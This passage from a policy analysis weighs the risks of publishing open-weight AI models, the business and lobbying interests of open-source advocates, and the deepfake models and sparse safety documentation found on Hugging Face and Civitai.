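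The advocates' conclusion depends most on their premise about added risk, which in turn depends most on how capable the model is. Punishing harmful use works fairly well when the harm is limited and the police can find the offender. It does little against a foreign criminal gang, and it comes too late for a biological attack that kills thousands of people, so for harms of that kind the law has to apply before release.

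A trial of biological risk would have to test a model with the modifications a determined user would make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends judging open models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning, a much harder test than counting refusals. CAISI did not run this test on GLM-5.2, but left the model's built-in safeguards in place and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

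For cyberattacks, the most informative result would be an open model that regularly defeats a network with active defenders, since the networks used so far had none. Open models lag closed models of the same ability by several months. If organisations with early access to closed models corrected most of the flaws those models found during that time, attackers using an open model would have fewer targets, which would suggest that open release adds less risk. A safeguard that independent teams could not remove with a realistic budget would help in both fields.

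Until such evidence exists, waiting to publish is easier to reverse than publishing now. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers for six months can still release the weights after testers and defenders have had time to work, but a developer that releases them today cannot take them back. Delay does burden researchers, small companies and anyone with confidential data. That burden is hard to justify for the great majority of open models, which are far behind the frontier, and much easier to justify for the few that set a new record in a dangerous skill.

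## What open-source organisations gain from the rules they seek

An organisation's interest in a rule is what it would gain or lose from it, regardless of what its staff believe. A model hub saves money if the law doesn't require it to inspect uploads, whatever its lawyers think of such a requirement. Knowing an organisation's interests helps predict which duties it will accept or resist and how it will behave where no law applies, though having an interest does not make its arguments wrong.

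### How the advocates earn their money

Platforms depend on scale, and free hosting pays only if accepting one more upload costs almost nothing. Hugging Face hosts models for free and sells related services. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the company's hub held over 1.2 million models, including more than 50,000 that make images from text. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, cites a 2022 valuation of $2 billion for Hugging Face and a 2023 partnership with Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft paid $7.5 billion for GitHub in 2018, as Kühn notes.

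If a law required the hub to have a reviewer spend ten minutes on every model, the reviews would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 111 people at 1,800 hours each. Reviewing only the image generators would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for five people. A duty to inspect uploads therefore threatens the business if it covers every model, but probably not if it covers only one risky category.

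Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving Llama away. It will have an interest in lenient rules for open-weight models only as long as it publishes such models. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, so all three profit when customers run a downloaded model, whoever made it.

EleutherAI has no comparable product to sell and has trained models on borrowed computers. A fixed amount of paperwork for each release takes up a much larger share of its resources than it would of Meta's. Foundations rarely train models, but they depend on people who train them or sell the results. The Linux Foundation relies on its corporate members, while Mozilla has a wider mix of supporters. Lobbyregister's *Mozilla Foundation* (2026), an entry in the German register of lobbyists, lists €21.8 million in donations for 2025. About 41% came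 from three American charities, for work on the arts, fellowships and computing education. The entry ranks unexplained "other" income above donations. Mozilla's browser business has long earned most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

| Type of organisation | Main income | Rule likely to cost it most | Rule likely to cost it little |
|---|---|---|---|
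| Platforms | Paid services for some of their many users | Liability for users' uploads | Safety tests by developers of the largest models |
| Companies that release weights | Advertising, or paid access to models | Limits on publishing the most capable models | Removal of harmful derivative models by hubs |
| Chip and cloud sellers | Chips and rented computers | Limits that leave customers fewer models to run | Documentation by model developers |
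| Nonprofit developers | Donations and borrowed computers | Fixed paperwork for every release | Tests required only above a high computing threshold |
| Foundations | Members' fees, grants and donations | Legal responsibility for projects they support | Duties on companies that sell AI products |

The last row does not show indirect pressure on foundations. A duty on companies that sell AI products places no direct burden on a foundation, but the companies that pay its fees may expect it to object.

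### What the lobbying records reveal

LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) lists annual EU lobbying budgets, as declared by May 2026, of more than €10 million for Meta, €9 million for Amazon and €7 million for Microsoft. These budgets cover every subject, from data protection to data-centre permits. The whole digital industry raised its lobbying spending from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*.

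The open-source organisations' filings are less useful. In Lobbyregister's *GitHub Germany GmbH* (2026), GitHub declares a lobbying budget of €0 and 0.00 full-time staff for 2024, yet it names Reda as its lobbyist and describes open-source AI as a special focus. The €0 figure may be accurate if another GitHub or Microsoft company pays for the work, but it doesn't measure GitHub's effort. Mozilla declares between €80,001 and €90,000 for lobbying in Germany in 2025, and a tenth of one full-time post. Its figure may be higher only because it counts more of its costs.

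Nobody can add up the nonprofits' spending in Brussels either, because organisations that register as non-commercial have not had to give the EU register a budget since September 2021 (LobbyFacts, *The Future Society*, 2024). American filings give amounts but combine subjects. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the newsletter writer cainhillier cites Microsoft paying one Washington firm $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to discuss AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance. The filing doesn't show how much of that money, if any, went to lobbying on open source.

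Records of meetings are better evidence of access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had registered that year by 12 October. Two-thirds were with companies and trade associations, and one in ten were with civil society. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it took the counts from public records. The counts do not show whether the meetings influenced policy, and the "industry" category does not separate companies that publish models from those that keep them closed.

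The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed a similar pattern. About 1,000 participants could comment, but Euronews (2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found technology companies had "structural advantages". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta criticised the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper in early 2025. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) also opposed that draft. The drafters were therefore under pressure from at least one very large company as well as from OSI when they made acceptable use policies optional that March.

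### Do large companies use volunteers as cover?

Critics suspect that large companies talk about volunteers and small developers to win relief for themselves. Some campaigns fit this description well.

In September 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, which ran as an advertisement in the *Financial Times*. MediaPost's *Criteo, Ericsson, Meta, Others Sign Open Letter To EU On AI Regulation* names SAP and Spotify among its backers. The letter warned that Europe would miss out on two cornerstones of AI, the first being "open" models that everyone can use and modify for free. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. Readers could easily have mistaken these supporters for independent voices. Most of the named signatories were companies, not volunteers, so the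 letter's appearance of independence came mainly from the word "open".

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has relied more directly on small developers in its arguments. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, use the firm's term "Little Tech" for start-ups and open-source developers, and argue that state AI laws burden them most. They warn that current state proposals would compel every developer of an open-source model to comply. Yet one of their main examples, New York's RAISE Act, applied only to large developers.

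Mistral played a similar part in Europe, where its supporters presented it as a young challenger that heavy rules would crush. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that the company was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the AI Act. Softer rules for Mistral could therefore also help one of the largest companies in the market, although the overlap does not prove that Microsoft directed the lobbying.

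According to minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft urged the Commission in March 2023 to focus regulation on the risk of applications "and not on the technology". During the final negotiations, Microsoft asked governments to exempt foundation models that had not been placed on the market. In a joint paper in July 2023, its subsidiary GitHub sought similar relief for components in open repositories. But EleutherAI and Creative Commons also signed the paper, and they had their own reasons for wanting this relief.

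The nonprofits have also taken positions that hurt large companies, which they would have little reason to do if they existed to give those companies cover. OSI complained to the Commission about Meta's Llama licence. The 2023 coalition accepted documentation duties for open models, while Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models. The only specific legislative aim in Mozilla's German filing is effective supervision and enforcement of the AI Act.

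The largest companies also do not need volunteers to get a hearing. During the AI Act negotiations, Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles, set out like the negotiators' working document. Volunteers give these companies a sympathetic example of developers without lawyers, which Meta cannot plausibly claim to be.

Many small developers also depend on large companies, so they have a reason to defend them even without being paid. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) describes opponents of SB 1047 who feared that Meta would stop publishing its models, leaving start-ups that cannot train their own with nothing to build on. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of a Stanford University AI institute, called the bill "troubling" and worried that it would concentrate the technology in a few big companies. Google and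 IBM help fund the institute, and IBM belonged to an alliance that opposed the bill. The funding is a reason to check Li's claim, but it doesn't refute it.

Legislators can test whether a company is citing volunteers to protect its own interests by offering relief only to volunteers and small nonprofits. In the copyright campaign, GitHub rejected such a limit because most volunteers work on commercial platforms. That objection was fair, and it also protected GitHub. A company that publishes its own frontier model would find it much harder to explain why an exemption for volunteers must include it.

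Open-source advocacy has served as cover for large companies' interests in particular campaigns, but not across the movement as a whole. More often, a large company and a volunteer developer want the same clause for different reasons, and the company gains more from it.

### Whether openness weakens large companies

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West examined the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power behind AI. They concluded that open release lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model but does not by itself reduce the concentration of power in the industry. They were disputing a claim advocates often make, that open release is a check on corporate power. Large companies can also benefit when unpaid outsiders improve their models and tools.

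Two later papers describe other benefits for companies. *Open, to What End?* (2026), a paper on search engines, argues that powerful corporations can improve their reputation by joining an open movement while doing little for its social aims. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* points to a company's control over what it opens, when, and on what conditions. Developers who rely on a company's free models have no right to its future models.

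Advocates reply that closed AI concentrates power more. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, calls this one of the most prominent arguments for giving people access. Solaiman also accepts part of the criticism, that even when a large company open-sources a system, the work on it serves that company's interests. *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*, an Open Source Initiative letter that Mozilla coordinated, argues that governments can run open technology on infrastructure they choose and change suppliers more easily.

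Both sides can be right, because they are describing different markets. A city government with an open model can move it from one cloud company to another, which makes the city less dependent on any one of them, but it will still rent from the same few companies. Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI* explains that the letter's remedy is investment in open-source AI. That could build European alternatives, and it would also bring public money to the industry that some of the 40-odd signatories come from.

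None of this justifies waiving safety duties for a large company that publishes its weights. If openness does limit the company's power, the public still gets that benefit when the company has to test the model.

### Who is missing from the coalitions

The individuals who maintain open-source projects are mostly represented by others. In its German filing, GitHub describes its work as representing software developers. The only specific legislative aim it lists there is more public support for maintaining open-source software, along the lines of Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. That support would benefit both maintainers and GitHub, which hosts much of their work.

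Code-hosting platforms and project maintainers have different interests in takedown rules. A law that protects a platform from liability if it removes a project as soon as anybody complains would suit the platform, but a maintainer could lose a harmless project because of a false complaint and spend weeks getting it back. Maintainers would want notice and a right of appeal, which cost the platform money. Legislators who hear only from platforms may never learn of the problem.

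People harmed by AI are further from the discussion. None of the eight organisations that wrote to MEPs in April 2023 exists to represent them. Hugging Face says its policy work draws on the needs and experiences of its community on the hub. That community includes people who upload and download image generators, but a woman whose face appears in a model may never have heard of the site. Solaiman notes that the people most affected by AI rarely work in large technology companies, and argues that they must be able to shape or refuse the systems.

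People harmed by hosted systems would sometimes agree with open-source advocates. An applicant rejected by an automated hiring service needs records of the decision and a company that can pay compensation. The advocates want to put the duties on the business that uses the system, which works well for the applicant if that business is easy to find and solvent. An open model could also help, because an expert could test it for bias without the seller's permission. But if the business has closed down, the applicant would want a claim against the model's developer, and the coalitions have argued against giving developers such duties.

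Officials' consultations have not made up for these absences. According to LobbyControl, 114 companies but only nine civil society organisations attended the five "reality check" workshops that the Commission held while preparing its 2025 package to simplify digital laws. Unpaid maintainers would have struggled to find time to attend, and victims might not have known that the workshops concerned them.

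### Deepfake models on the hubs

Hubs' handling of harmful uploads when the law requires little of them is better evidence of their priorities than their statements to legislators. Hawkins and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied models hosted on Hugging Face and Civitai that make realistic images of identifiable people. Civitai is a hub popular with users of image generators.

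Researchers found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were small add-on files that enable an existing generator to reproduce a new face. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a powerful consumer graphics card. Some of the people shown were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

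The researchers then labelled by hand variants of two popular families of generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. The table combines their counts for both.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Variants made to depict identifiable people | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Downloads of those variants | About 78,000 a month | About 1.5 million in total |
| Written rule at the time | No content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents | No suggestive images of real people; no explicit ban on models made without consent |

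The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the team used different download thresholds for the two sites and counted only add-on files on Civitai, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference. About 96% of the deepfake variants depicted women. The team did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so it could not measure how many of the models people used to make sexual images. But there were strong hints of such use in the models' names, tags and descriptions, and 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy".

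Hugging Face had a stricter rule than Civitai, and Hawkins and colleagues judged that all of the deepfake models on Hugging Face probably broke it. They found no reference to consent in any description they examined. The company let users report models but seemed to act mainly after a complaint. Civitai's policy had a bigger gap, since it allowed a model trained on sexual images of a real person as long as the sample pictures on the page were modest.

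Civitai could have enforced its rules more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models meant to make realistic images of children. One user had uploaded 975 of the deepfake models, so closing that account would have removed nearly 3% of them. Civitai left the gap in its policy open until May 2025, when pressure from payment companies gave it a financial reason to ban all models of real people.

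GitHub's policies also forbid projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent. They permit code that exploits software flaws if it is for research and does not support an ongoing attack. The Oxford team did not examine GitHub, so its findings do not show how well the company enforces these rules.

Black Forest Labs released its image generator Flux in August 2024. By that December, 44.3% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people. The company later joined GitHub and Hugging Face in asking California for lighter duties towards licensees who alter image generators, though it almost certainly knew what some of those licensees were doing.

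Rules against particular content work well for models whose names make their purpose obvious. They work much less well for a general language model that can help with cyberattacks, because nobody can detect that danger without testing the model. A hub has little reason to pay for testing if it can lawfully host the model without it.

### How many models carry safety documentation

Hugging Face encourages developers to publish a model card with each model, and several studies have counted how many cards deal with safety.

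| Study | Cards examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *RiskRAG* (2025) | About 450,000, July 2024 | About 14% had a section on risks |
| *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) | 64,116 with such a section | About 15% of these had substantive risk information |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) | 100 of various types | Many mentioned safety evaluation, but few described it in depth |
| Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, January 2026 | 75.2% had safety-specific fields; 21.2% had an acceptable use policy |
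| *Learning From the Best* (2026) | 18 popular models | 12 covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse |

The first two studies appear to use the same collection of cards. Together, they imply that only about 2% of models (9,668 of 450,000) came with substantive information about risks. The rate is much higher among popular models, and that rate matters more because many uploads are experiments that few people use.

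A model card's safety section can still contain little information. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae and colleagues searched cards for safety-related words and found many that warned of harmful output without describing any test. A company choosing a model for a medical helpline needs more than a warning that the model may make mistakes. It needs to know which medical questions the developer tried and how often the answers were wrong.

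### When interests match risk reduction

Documentation is one area where advocates can gain from safer conduct. Researchers from Stanford and Hugging Face added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. But Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and how much its card said about safety and governance. Users seem to reward instructions more than warnings, so the desire for downloads gives developers and hubs a strong reason to document models but a weak one to describe their risks. A law requiring test results would supply some of that missing information, with little extra work for a developer that had already run the tests.

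Requiring access for auditors suits open-weight companies better, because they already provide much of it by publishing their weights. Mandatory outside testing could therefore give them an advantage over closed rivals. The advantage shrinks if the tests must happen before release, because both kinds of developer then have to give outsiders access to an unreleased model and may have to delay a product.

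Requests for workable drafting are usually neutral. Perault and Ramaswamy object that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, did not limit its duties to models developed or sold in the state. Read literally, the bill could have covered a developer in Washington State who did no business in California. Legislators could correct this in one sentence without reducing anyone's protection in California. Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that states should regulate harmful uses and leave model development to Congress, which would remove protection. Legislators can make the correction without granting this larger request.

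The platforms' interests conflict with risk reduction most directly over liability for hosting. The deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face did little harm to the hubs, and most of the harm fell on the women depicted. Liability would make the hubs bear some of the consequences. They can fairly object that liability for every upload would push them to remove harmless work too, but that objection justifies limiting the duty to models a hub knows about or to categories it has the resources to review, not removing the duty altogether.

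Limits on publishing the most capable models would harm Meta, Nvidia and the cloud companies far more than they would harm volunteers. Nonprofits such as EleutherAI do not train such models. They would lose a valuable chance to study and build on them, but they would not face testing requirements or lose sales. When a company opposes such a limit on behalf of small developers, legislators should ask how many small developers have trained a model that the limit would cover.
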